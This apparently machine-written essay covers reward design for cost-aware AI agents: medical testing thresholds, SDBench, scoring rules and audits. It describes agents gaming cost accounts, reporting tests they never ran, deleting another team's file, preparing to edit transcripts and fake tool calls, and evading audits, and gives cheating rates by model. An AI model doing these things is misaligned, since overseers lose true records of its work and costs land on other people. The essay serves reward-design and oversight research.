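The testing threshold is now 0.33%. If the test is also invasive, with a 1% chance of a complication as bad as missing the disease, the threshold rises to 1.4%. De Rooij and colleagues likewise say that when a test is invasive or a clinic has few resources, waiting may be better than testing a patient whose risk only just exceeds the threshold.

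Harms also accumulate across checks. If an agent ran 20 independent tests on a healthy patient, each with a 5% false-positive rate, it would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Each alarm can lead to further tests, which carry their own risks. Delay also does harm, most obviously to a stroke patient. In software, if a fault is costing a shop $1,000 a minute, delaying the repair for a ten-minute dry run costs $10,000.

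The *NEJM AI* cost study found that language models ordered too many tests, so over-testing is a risk for agents that have not been trained to limit costs. SDBench has no healthy patients, so it cannot show whether a cost term reduces over-testing without also removing useful checks.

The calculation therefore has to include the harm of false alarms as well as the $1 million price of a missed disease. If a developer left out that harm, the agent would test everyone with a risk above about 0.06%, even though testing patients whose risk is between 0.06% and 0.33% does more harm than good.

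## How agents can game the cost account

An objective can put the right price on a missed disease and on a false alarm and still go wrong, because it works from the cost account and not from the real cost. An agent can lower the recorded figure by buying fewer or cheaper tests, as the developer intended. It can also widen the gap between the record and what the tests really cost. There are five main ways to do this:

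| What the agent does | What goes wrong in the account | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moves work to actions without a price | It leaves out a real cost | Behaviour on SDBench fits, but the cause is unproven |
| Packs several tests into one counted call | Its unit no longer matches the work | Predicted only |
| Passes the cost to someone else or to a later stage | The cost lands outside it | Observed |
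| Reports a test it never ran | It shows a result that nobody bought | Observed |
| Alters the record | Its figures are false | Observed attempts |

In the observed cases, the agents were mostly trying to finish a task or satisfy a grader, not to reduce costs. The claim that a cost penalty would produce the same behaviour is an inference.

### Lowering the cost or lowering the reading

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to separate an incentive to spend less from an incentive to influence the measurement. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. Special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility, which here means its reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can influence its utility through X. In symbols, the incentive exists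 if

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U] for some alternative decision *d*,

where U is the utility under the agent's best policy, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X alone took the value it would have had under *d*. This is possible only if the diagram contains a path from the decision through X to the utility.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's opinions. But posts also change opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to make the user's opinions more predictable.

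The simplest diagram for a cost account is

decision → real cost → recorded cost → reward.

Here the agent can lower the recorded cost only by lowering the real one. If the agent writes its own spending log, the diagram gains a second route:

decision → recorded cost → reward.

With a penalty of 0.0001 per dollar, an agent can raise its reward by 0.05 by leaving a $500 scan out of the log, while ordering the same scan and reaching the same diagnosis. The recorded cost has an instrumental control incentive in both diagrams, so the incentive alone doesn't indicate a problem. The developer has to look for a path from the agent's decision to the recorded cost that doesn't pass through the real cost.

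If the account omits a cost, such as the patient's time, that cost does not affect the reward, so the agent has no incentive to raise or lower it. The agent can still take up more of the patient's time as a side effect, for example by choosing four cheap visits over one expensive morning because they earn a higher reward. Protecting the log from tampering does not prevent this.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) criticises an earlier definition of incentives for including events that the agent cannot bring about. An agent would score higher if the hospital halved the price of scans, but it has no reason to pursue this unless its actions can change the price list. A developer who gives an agent new permissions should therefore redraw its causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that an agent can also benefit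 from controlling a variable because doing so would give it better information. For example, MAI-DxO's budget tracker only estimates the price of each test, so an agent that sought more accurate estimates would be trying to make better choices rather than to cheat.

The diagram shows only which incentives are possible. Their strength depends on the numbers, and experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model will find the second route.

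### Free questions on SDBench

SDBench shows how a cost account can shape an agent's behaviour without any intent to cheat. Nori and colleagues treat consecutive questions as one visit, which costs $300 and ends when the agent orders a test. Further questions in the same visit are free, but a follow-up question after a test result starts a new visit and costs another $300. An agent with ten questions pays $300 if it asks them all at the start, and $600 if it keeps five until after a blood test. Optimising against this account would therefore favour a long first interview and no return to the patient, even when a test result raised an obvious question.

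According to one secondary account of the *Science* study, the system asked an average of 25.5 questions before its first test, and the physicians asked 5.6. This fits the first half of that prediction. The physicians' figure is at least plausible, since the physicians in the preprint asked 6.6 questions per case in total. At these counts, each question in the opening visit costs the system about $12 and the physicians about $54.

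The difference may have a cause other than the flat fee, because asking more questions is often good medical practice. In the hand-sanitiser case, one question to the patient replaced a brain scan. Dr. Stewardship also made the panel consider whether a question could replace a test. The physicians also had to type every question, which took effort that the account didn't record, while a language model can ask 25 questions as easily as five. Running the system again with a separate charge for each question would show how much the flat fee matters.

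The account probably leaves out only a small cost. If each of 20 extra questions took a minute and a minute of the appointment cost $5, the bill would rise by $100, far too little to change the comparison between MAI-DxO's settings. The simulation may distort the value of questions more than their price. The gatekeeper answers at once in clinical language and has the full case file, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes hide the truth.

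SDBench also leaves out the cost of running the model, about $0.15 a case. That is less than 0.01% of the budgeted panel's bill, so it hardly matters in medicine. For a coding agent, computing can be most of the bill, so leaving it out would reward the agent for replacing a cheap test with hours of reasoning.

Nori and colleagues list other missing costs, including patients' travel and the time doctors spend writing reports. Travel matters more for incentives, because ordering tests one at a time cut MAI-DxO's average bill by more than $1,000. In a real clinic, extra journeys and days of waiting would offset some of that saving.

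### Several tests in one call

Many training penalties are based on the number of calls, regardless of what each call contains. An agent could lower its count by writing one script that sends 50 searches or by putting several questions into one query.

Suppose an agent can buy the test that is right 80% of the time, each test really costs $500, and a correct answer is worth $10,000. The account charges $500 per call, however many tests the call includes:

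| Tests per call | Accuracy | Recorded cost | Real cost | Net value on the account | Real net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, until one answer leads by two | 94.1% | $1,471 | $1,471 | $7,941 | $7,941 |
| 2, until one answer leads by two | 94.1% | $735 | $1,471 | $8,676 | $7,941 |
| 21, in a single call | 99.9% | $500 | $10,500 | $9,490 | −$510 |

The agent in the last row looks best on both accuracy and cost, although its tests cost more than a correct answer is worth. A developer who watched only for falling accuracy would miss the problem, because this kind of gaming can lower the error rate, whereas premature closure and skipped checks tend to raise it.

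No one has yet clearly measured whether a call penalty causes agents to pack more queries into each call. Researchers who report that training reduced the number of calls could also report how many queries, pages or tokens those calls contained. Packing can also be legitimate, since one request for 20 records may use fewer resources than 20 requests. SDBench mostly avoids the problem for medical tests, because its price lookup can assign several billing codes to a single order.

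### Costs that fall on someone else

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case in which an agent was assigned to free space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent did well as measured by space freed, but the other team had to replace the file.

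The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. It counts as cheating any run in which the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gray Swan's own page lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

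These rates cover cheating of every kind, so they don't show how often an agent would game a cost account, but they do show that this will depend heavily on the model. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If that holds for cost accounts, a loophole that saves only a few cents per task could also lead to more serious misbehaviour.

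An agent can even more easily pass its costs to another agent. If a coordinating agent is charged for its own searches but not for those of the assistants it calls, it should delegate every search. This form of gaming is a prediction. Charging the coordinator for all of its assistants' costs would prevent it.

### Answers shaped to the grader

An agent can also pass work to a later stage by giving an answer too vague to be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a patient's history and microscope findings, lists possible diseases and requests further examinations. A larger model then checks whether the true diagnosis is on the list. This grader favoured broad descriptions that matched many diseases,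 so the model could earn reward without giving a precise diagnosis.

Their reward included no penalty for examinations, so the grader alone caused the vagueness. A cost penalty would strengthen the incentive to be vague. If "lymphoma" earns full marks and the test that identifies the type costs $1,000, an agent scores higher by skipping the test. The next doctor then has to order it, because the treatment depends on the type. SDBench's rubric guards against this by marking a diagnosis as wrong if it lacks detail that would change the patient's further tests or prognosis.

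Hua and colleagues also found that models added rare diseases to the list in every case. They attribute this to unusual cases in the training data, and their formula shows when it pays. A correct diagnosis in position *i* earns

e^(−i/τ) / Σ e^(−j/τ),

where the sum runs over all positions on the list and τ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. A new disease at the end takes a share *s* of the total and reduces every other share by the same proportion. If E is the expected reward before the addition and *p* the probability of the new disease, the expected reward becomes (1 − s)E + sp, which is higher than E whenever *p* is greater than E. On a case that the model can't solve, E is close to zero, so almost any extra guess pays. Adding a guess is also free, while the examination that would make it unnecessary may not be.

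The researchers responded with a 0.3-point penalty for two kinds of diagnosis. One kind contradicts the facts, such as a disease that a patient of that sex cannot have. The other is too broad to be useful because it matches most of the related but incorrect diagnoses that the original case report considered. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of these incorrect diagnoses, so the second check can apply to fewer than half of them.

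An agent rewarded for empathy at each turn could also learn to keep repeating reassuring phrases, which would use the patient's time at no loss to the agent. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to interview patients and had another language model score each turn on eight qualities, including empathy. On a benchmark of medical interviews, the trained model scored 93.8 for empathy, compared with 63.2 for a version trained without the turn-by-turn reward. Human annotators also preferred its conversations, so much of the gain may be genuine.

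Lai and colleagues let a safety failure override all the other scores, so that a high score for kindness couldn't make up for dangerous advice. Without that rule, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. That is about four versus nine replies in 500 cases, too few to be sure of the effect. The researchers also counted them with their own automated evaluator.

### Invented tests and altered records

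An agent that reports a test it never ran gets credit without using the resources the test requires. Suppose a developer, worried about lost databases, adds 0.01 points for each backup check that an agent reports. The agent earns the points whether or not it runs the check, and it uses fewer resources if it only reports one.

Language models do invent actions of this kind. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run computer code when it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged the claim, the model defended it with further inventions. The model faced no cost penalty and may have been imitating how people describe their work, but the effect on a cost account would be the same whatever the cause.

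Agents have also tried to change the record of their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that agents had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts and had built working prototypes for faking tool calls, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their goal. An agent that expects an audit can therefore have a motive to falsify the evidence the audit will use.

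Asking an agent about its behaviour afterwards is a weak safeguard. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models all took prohibited shortcuts in cybersecurity tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked about this behaviour, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

### Upcoding in hospitals

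Hospital billing is a human parallel that has been measured. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays a hospital a fixed amount per admission that depends on the diagnosis code, and the hospital chooses the code. Leemore Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied a 1988 reform that substantially changed the prices for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by upcoding, or assigning patients to better-paid codes. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses whose prices had risen most, or treated them more intensively.

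The price change thus affected the records much more than the care. Changing a code is far easier than changing how a hospital treats people, and an agent that can affect its own cost account can similarly change the recorded cost more easily than how it gathers information. The comparison is limited because hospital staff knew the payment rules, while an agent in training might find a loophole only by trial and error.

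In SDBench, a language model turns each order into the billing codes that determine its price, much as a medical coder would. This has worked well so far, but only on orders from agents and doctors who had no reason to word them misleadingly. An agent trained on the resulting costs might learn wordings that produce a cheaper code for the same test. Nobody has reported this on SDBench, and comparing the codes with the results the agent received would help detect it.

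### Metering, pricing and raw output

The most direct defence is to keep the cost record where the agent can't alter it. This removes the arrow in the causal diagram that runs directly from the decision to the recorded cost. SDBench already does much of this, because a separate program calculates the bill from the agent's orders. The agent can't delete an order or get a result without asking the gatekeeper for it. In software, the search engine or database could similarly log each request on a system for which the agent has no password. The July incident suggests that capable agents may get past such barriers. Protecting the record also does nothing about costs that it doesn't include.

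Charging for the resources an agent uses, such as computing time or records retrieved, removes the advantage of packing. If SDBench charged $20 a question instead of $300 a visit, a 25-question interview would cost $500 and a single follow-up question would cost $20. The agent would then have no incentive to ask endless questions at the start or to avoid going back. But someone has to set each price, and an agent will shift its work towards whichever resource is underpriced.

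To stop an agent from inventing tests, a developer can give credit only for raw output that comes directly from the tool. The agent's copy of the output isn't enough, because a language model can write a convincing test report. Even genuine output proves only that something ran. A coding agent could run a test that can't fail and submit the authentic pass, so the developer also has to specify which check counts.

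### Random audits

Reviewing a random sample of runs can catch forms of gaming that the developer didn't anticipate. AISI, the UK institute that ran the tests of five models, used a language model to read each agent's full reasoning and actions. It checked this monitor against cheating that people had identified, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript-review tool found, and also warns that the tool may have missed some.

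One kind of cheating in NIST's review is solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it wasn't supposed to have, such as a published solution. An agent that found the published answer to an SDBench case would need no tests, and the cost account would show an accurate diagnosis at a very low price.

Whether audits deter gaming depends on how the agent learns. Suppose hiding a $500 scan gains the agent 0.05 points, and auditors review 2% of runs and detect 80% of the falsified records they see, so they catch 1.6% of falsifications. If the agent maximises its average reward, a deduction of more than about 3.1 points for each falsification caught is enough to deter it from hiding the scan.

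The same audits can fail in training with GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same question. Suppose 16 attempts are all correct and equally expensive, but one hides a scan. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 if the auditors miss it and −3.87 if they catch it, however large the deduction. With a 1.6% chance of being caught, its average advantage is +3.75, so training reinforces hiding the scan. In such a group, no deduction will work unless the auditors catch more than half of the falsifications. A developer who trains this way should check the records of every run automatically instead of relying on occasional audits with heavy penalties.

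Random audits can still help measure how much agents game the account. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen runs and find no falsified records, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all runs contain one, provided they would have recognised every case. Planting some falsified records in the sample would show how many the auditors miss. Auditors can also estimate the full cost of each sampled run, including the patient's time and the work left for others, and compare it with the agent's account. If the gap widens as training continues, the agent is probably learning to lower the recorded cost rather than the actual cost.

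## Paying an agent to gather the right amount of information

Sequential design theory assumes that whoever chooses the tests also wants the right answer and bears the full cost of finding it. An agent that leaves a scan out of its cost account doesn't meet that assumption. Economists have studied the more general problem in which forecasters, employees or drug companies gather evidence that someone else relies on. Some of their work also applies to trained agents.

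### Honesty and effort

A proper scoring rule pays for probability forecasts so that a forecaster earns the most, on average, by stating its true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which deducts the squared error. If the agent says that a patient has disease A with probability *q*, it loses (1 − q)² if the patient has A and q² otherwise. An agent that believes the probability is 80% loses 0.16 on average by saying 80%, 0.17 by saying 70% and 0.20 by saying 100%.

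A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the model no reason to state a probability of 80%. *SanSi* (2026) explains that this reward is highest on average when the model puts all its probability on one option, so it trains the answer but not the probability. Subtracting the model's stated probability from the reward corrects this, because training then reduces the squared error.

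An agent that has run no tests can still honestly say 50%, though. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out that any proper rule gives an agent reason to report its forecast truthfully, but some proper rules give it little reason to gather better information first.

In the 80% example, running a second test before answering does not raise expected accuracy. But the test has a 68% chance of raising the agent's confidence from 80% to 94.1% and a 32% chance of returning it to 50%. The expected squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.118, so a quadratic score rewards the agent for running the test.

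How much a test adds to the average payment depends on the curvature of the payment rule. Let R(p) be the average payment to an honest forecaster with belief *p*. A test spreads the belief out, here from 80% to either 94.1% or 50%, without changing its average. This spread raises the average payment if R curves upwards over that range, but not if R is a straight line. With a reward for accuracy, R is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is straight from 50% to 100%, so the test adds nothing.

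The table shows what one more test is worth under three rules, each scaled so that a certain, correct forecast earns $5,000 more than a forecast of 50%. The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened.

| Current lead | Accuracy | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,390 |
| 1 | $0 | $847 | $912 |
| 2 | $0 | $123 | $326 |

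A proper score therefore helps an agent that looks only one test ahead, which would otherwise stop at a lead of one. It can also change when a perfect planner stops. At $500 a test, a perfect planner paid for accuracy or by the quadratic rule stops at a lead of two, while one paid by the logarithmic rule keeps testing until it reaches a lead of three.

### Scoring rules that buy precision

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, worked out how much evidence different rules buy. Their expert has to forecast whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. The expert starts with no idea of the bias and can flip the coin today as often as it likes, at a cost of *c* per flip. After *n* flips, the next one raises the expected payment by about

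p(1 − p) · R″(p) / (2n²),

where R″ is the curvature of R. The expert stops when this falls below *c*, after about √(p(1 − p) · R″(p) / 2c) flips. To double the number of flips, the payments have to be four times as large. To halve the expert's average error, they have to be sixteen times as large.

Doubling every payment would make any rule look better, so Neyman and colleagues compare rules that pay a perfect forecaster the same amount on average. They then derive the rule with the smallest average error. Among common rules, the logarithmic rule's error is about 3% larger than this minimum, the quadratic rule's about 10% and the spherical rule's about 17%.

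These averages cover coins of every bias, so they don't show a difference between the rules that matters for rare harms. Suppose a perfect forecaster would earn $10,000 on average and a flip costs one cent. By the formula, an agent paid under the quadratic rule buys about 1,730 flips of a fair coin but only about 340 of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, it buys about 1,610 flips of either coin. An agent that has to estimate a small risk therefore has much more reason to investigate it under the logarithmic rule. However, under that rule a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses an unlimited amount, and capping the loss changes the rule.

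Like Chernoff's result, the comparison is exact only as the price of a test approaches zero, but simulations with higher prices gave broadly similar results.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite extreme, a single act of effort that the forecaster either makes or doesn't, with a limit on payments. The best rule then has a V-shaped R with its tip at the forecaster's current belief. For an agent who is 80% sure the patient has A, such a rule amounts to a choice between two bets: $2,500 if the patient has A, or $10,000 if the patient has B. Each bet pays $2,000 on average. Running the second test before choosing raises the average by $1,200, to $3,200. Under the quadratic rule, with payments also limited to between $0 and $10,000, the test raises the average by only $424.

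The same bets give the agent no reason to run its first test, because afterward it would be indifferent between them at 80% and would still choose the B bet at 20%. To set the right bets, the developer therefore has to know the agent's belief before the test. Without that knowledge, the quadratic rule is a sensible choice. Li and colleagues show that it can be far from the best rule in a particular case, but stays within a constant factor of the best rule that doesn't use this knowledge.

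They also warn against averaging separate scores for many items. If studying a case gives a reviewer a one-in-*n* chance of learning the truth about each of *n* items, averaging the scores makes the incentive to study shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Letting the reviewer pick the single item that counts, after doing the work, keeps the incentive roughly constant. Giving an agent this choice would be a mistake in safety checks, since it could ignore a dangerous item and pick another.

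### Proper scores in training

Developers already use proper scores to train language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a proper score for the confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) presents this approach as a remedy for the incentive to guess that all-or-nothing grading creates. To make such an agent consider whether a test is worth running, a developer would still have to subtract the test's cost from the reward.

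The confidence scale must also be fine enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that even if a model can state only certain values, a suitable reward leads it to choose one of the two allowed values on either side of its true belief. This protects honesty, but a coarse scale can still remove the incentive to gather more information. If the model could state only 20% or 80%, R would again be a straight line from 50% to 100%, and the second test would not raise the expected reward.

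Proper rules also assume that the agent maximises its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) adapts the payments for forecasters who dislike risk, but the designer has to know their preferences. Training with GRPO can also break the assumption, so developers who use it should check that the agent's stated probabilities remain calibrated.

### When cost is easier to measure than thoroughness

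A proper score needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. Often nobody can observe whether an agent was thorough, while its bill is known to the cent. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study this situation for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

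In their model, an employee divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured one (2). The best payment per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from slightly more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the employee's personal cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. The denominator accounts for the employee's dislike of risk, *r*, and the measurement noise, σ², and equals 1 if either is zero.

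Suppose a developer measures how much money an agent saves but not how thorough it is. If each dollar saved displaces thoroughness worth 60 cents, the agent should earn 40 cents for saving it. If the displaced thoroughness is worth more than a dollar, the best reward for saving is negative. A developer who set the cost penalty at the full price of a test would be ignoring the value of the lost thoroughness.

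Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where any incentive does harm. A builder's courtesy and attention to detail are essential but impossible to measure, while finishing on time is easy to measure. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for careful work. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

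They suggest two alternatives to weak incentives. An employer can restrict what the employee may do, which for a trained agent would mean a list of compulsory checks that no cost penalty can remove. Or the employer can separate easily measured tasks from the others by putting them in different jobs. One agent could decide which checks a case needs, with no reward for saving money, and a second could earn a reward for carrying them out cheaply. MAI-DxO divides its panel in a similar way, but a single model plays every role, so training it on one cost-penalised reward would undo the separation.

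### What carries over to a model without a wage

Because a model receives no wage and gives up no leisure, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the wage with the weights in the reward and leisure with a limited amount of computation. They assume only that the model behaves as if it were maximising some weighted sum of qualities, not that it wants anything. They propose testing this assumption by changing budgets and prices and checking whether the model's choices stay consistent.

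In their model, an agent gives each measured quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and each unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w, where *w* is the quality's true value, *r* is its weight in the reward, and λ is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour. Suppose economy is measured and thoroughness is not, both have a true value of 1, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5 and economy has a weight of 1 in the reward, the agent spends 20% of its effort on thoroughness, when 50% would be best. Halving economy's weight in the reward raises this to 31%.

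Wang and Huang conclude that any optimised agent will neglect unmeasured qualities. This follows almost directly from giving those qualities a lower weight, so it is a reason to look for neglect but doesn't show how large it is. In this example the best reward for economy would be zero, because the agent already values economy correctly. The language models in the *NEJM AI* study overspent and did not value economy correctly, so a weak cost penalty is easier to defend than none.

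The premises of the employee model hold to different degrees:

- **Effort on one task reduces effort on the other.** This holds at least as well for a cost-aware agent, since skipping a check lowers the bill directly. But a well-chosen question can improve both economy and thoroughness, as it did in the hand-sanitiser case.
- **The agent does some unmeasured work unpaid.** A model has habits of checking from its earlier training. If the reward contains no cost term, nothing pushes against a habit that leaves the answer unchanged. With even a small penalty, long training can wear the habit away, much as a small bonus makes the builder careless. Limits on how far the model may drift from its starting point slow this down.
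- **The agent dislikes risk.** There is no obvious equivalent in a model, but the argument doesn't need one, since the builder's fixed wage is best even without it.
- **The agent responds to the terms of its contract.** During training, the algorithm makes sure of this. A description of incentives in a prompt is much weaker.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested the last point in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks. Incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success, but giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but the results give little support for treating a bonus promised in a prompt like a wage.

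### Stopping when the approver is satisfied

Some agents' rewards depend more on getting approval than on being right. A coding agent, for example, may earn its reward when a reviewer accepts its change. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies this problem with drug companies in mind. A company pays for trials, and it profits from approval whether or not the drug works. A regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. Everyone sees the trial results, and the company chooses when to stop testing.

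If the company can ask for approval only once, it stops researching as soon as the regulator is willing to approve. At that point the regulator expects no gain from approval, so it gets no value from the research.

The 80% test shows how far this can be from Wald's solution, in which one decision maker bears every cost and receives every benefit. Suppose a software change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each test costs the agent $50, and approval earns it $500. The reviewer gains $1,000 from approving a safe change and loses $16,000 from approving an unsafe one, and so breaks even at 94.1%. Ignoring the cost of delay, which the original model includes, the stopping points are:

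| | Agent that asks once for approval | Wald's single decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and seeks or grants approval at | 94.1% (a lead of two) | 99.6% (a lead of four) |
| Gives up at | 20% (one result behind) | 5.9% (two results behind) |
| Unsafe changes among those approved | 5.9% | 0.4% |

The agent is too quick to seek approval and too quick to abandon a change that gets a bad first result. Requiring stronger evidence for approval solves only the first problem. If the reviewer requires four more good results than bad ones, the agent still gives up when it falls one result behind. If the reviewer requires six more, the agent doesn't run any tests.

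Henry and Ottaviani prove that when research is costly, the party paying for it always gives up too early, and earlier still when the standard is higher. A reviewer, such as a drug regulator, who can keep asking for more evidence without paying for it ends up with a standard that discourages research. Both sides are better off if the reviewer commits in advance to a more lenient standard. When research is expensive enough, even letting the company decide when to stop is better for the two sides together than letting the regulator set the standard, because strict approval blocks too many good drugs.

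The same incentive arises when an automated judge replaces the reviewer. An agent that needs a rating above 90 to answer, as in *SearchArt*, has reason to stop at 91. A developer can set the threshold where Wald's decision maker would stop and pay part of the cost of tests, so that the agent doesn't give up too soon. The developer can also make the reward for approval depend on whether the change later proves safe.

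All of this assumes that the agent can't hide bad results. The outcome would be the same if the agent saw the results privately, as long as it could prove what it found and the reviewer could see how long the research lasted. A reviewer who sees two passes but not how long the research took can't tell whether the agent ran two tests or ten.

### Pandora's Regret

An evaluator can also score a forecast by the cost of the search it leads to. In *Pandora's Regret*, Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) derive such a score from a version of Weitzman's box problem. A doctor tests for one disease at a time, in descending order of forecast probability divided by price, until a test finds the disease the patient has. The score is based on the expected cost of the earlier tests for other diseases. Because the evaluator doesn't know what tests will cost in each clinic, the score averages over prices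 drawn independently and uniformly between zero and a maximum.

The result is a simple formula. For each wrong disease, let *r* be the probability of the true disease divided by the probability of the wrong one. The penalty is

3 − 2r if r ≤ 1, and 1/r² if r > 1,

and the score is the average penalty divided by 3, with lower scores being better. Suppose the patient has A and test prices range from $0 to $1,000. A forecast of 40% for A and 30% for each of two other diseases leads to an average of $188 in unnecessary tests. A forecast of 40%, 59% and 1% leads to $274, because the doctor will usually test for the wrong disease first. The logarithmic rule scores both forecasts the same, since it looks only at the 40%.

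Flores and colleagues prove that the score is strictly proper, so any forecast other than the true probabilities does worse on average. They then ranked 597 image-recognition models by their score, the logarithmic rule and accuracy, using a dataset of skin lesions and one of eye scans, and compared each ranking with one based on simulated diagnostic costs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their score reached 0.86 and 0.90, the logarithmic rule 0.84 and 0.88, and accuracy 0.77 and 0.87. The advantage over the logarithmic rule is small, and the simulation used the same search procedure as the score. When the researchers distorted the probabilities of the wrong diseases, which the logarithmic rule ignores, their score reached 0.75 on the skin images and the logarithmic rule 0.19.

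The main version assumes that tests are never wrong. An appendix accounts for errors by adjusting each test's price. If a test costs *c*, detects a share *s* of true cases and gives false alarms at rate *f*, each leading to follow-up costing *C*, its effective price is (c + fC)/s. A $200 test that detects 80% of cases, with a 10% false-alarm rate and $1,000 of follow-up, has an effective price of $375. With this adjustment, the order of tests remains optimal only if the errors of different tests are independent once the true disease is known. Two readings of the same poor tissue sample would not meet this condition, so the order would be only approximately optimal.

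Two further assumptions limit the score's use as a reward for cost-aware agents. It assumes that each test bears on only one disease, which is rarely true of a blood test, and that the search never stops before finding the answer, so premature closure can't occur. The penalty for ranking a lethal disease last is therefore at most the price of testing for everything else first, no matter how many patients would die if a real agent stopped too early. The score is better suited to comparing how well models rank possible diagnoses than to deciding when an agent should stop testing.

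### What a reward designer has to observe

Each of these results gives a developer something to use, at the price of having to observe something:

| What to borrow | What the developer has to observe |
|---|---|
| A proper score for stated probabilities, minus the cost of tests | The true outcome and the real cost |
| A rule tuned to pay for one particular test | The agent's belief before that test |
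| A weaker cost penalty, with compulsory checks | How much thoroughness each dollar saved displaces, and whether the checks ran |
| An approval standard fixed in advance | Every test result, including the bad ones, and the cost of further tests |
| Pandora's Regret | The true answer, plausible test prices and error rates |

The true outcome is often the hardest to get, but the developer can choose which outcome to score. In the database example, 5% of backups are unusable and the $1 backup check catches 98% of those, but the check is worth nothing to an agent scored on completed migrations. Suppose the agent must also state the probability that its backup works, and loses $10,000 times the squared error. If the check gives no false alarms, it cuts the expected squared error from 0.0475 to about 0.001, so it is worth $465 to the agent.

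To score that forecast, somebody has to find out whether the backup works. Restoring a random 2% of backups would be enough for an agent that maximises its average reward, since the check would still be worth about $9. The developer has to choose the sample independently of the agent's forecast. If it restored only the backups the agent had called doubtful, the agent could avoid both the check and the score by saying every backup was fine.

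## Where sequential design theory fits real agents and where it fails

A developer can build limits on error rates into a cost-aware agent's objective, as in Wald's test, and let the agent save money only within those limits. The theory then gives the amount of evidence each decision needs, but that amount is right only if the developer has described the tests correctly, which is hard for real agents.

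### Unequal limits and unequal evidence

Suppose an agent must decide whether a patient has a dangerous disease, using a test that is right 80% of the time. The developer will accept false alarms in 10% of healthy patients but misses in only 0.1% of sick ones. By Wald's formula, the agent can treat the patient once the evidence favours disease by about 10 to 1, but can dismiss the patient only once it favours health by about 900 to 1. Each result shifts the evidence by a factor of 4, so the agent can treat after two more positive results than negative ones (16 to 1), but needs five more negatives than positives to dismiss the patient (1,024 to 1).

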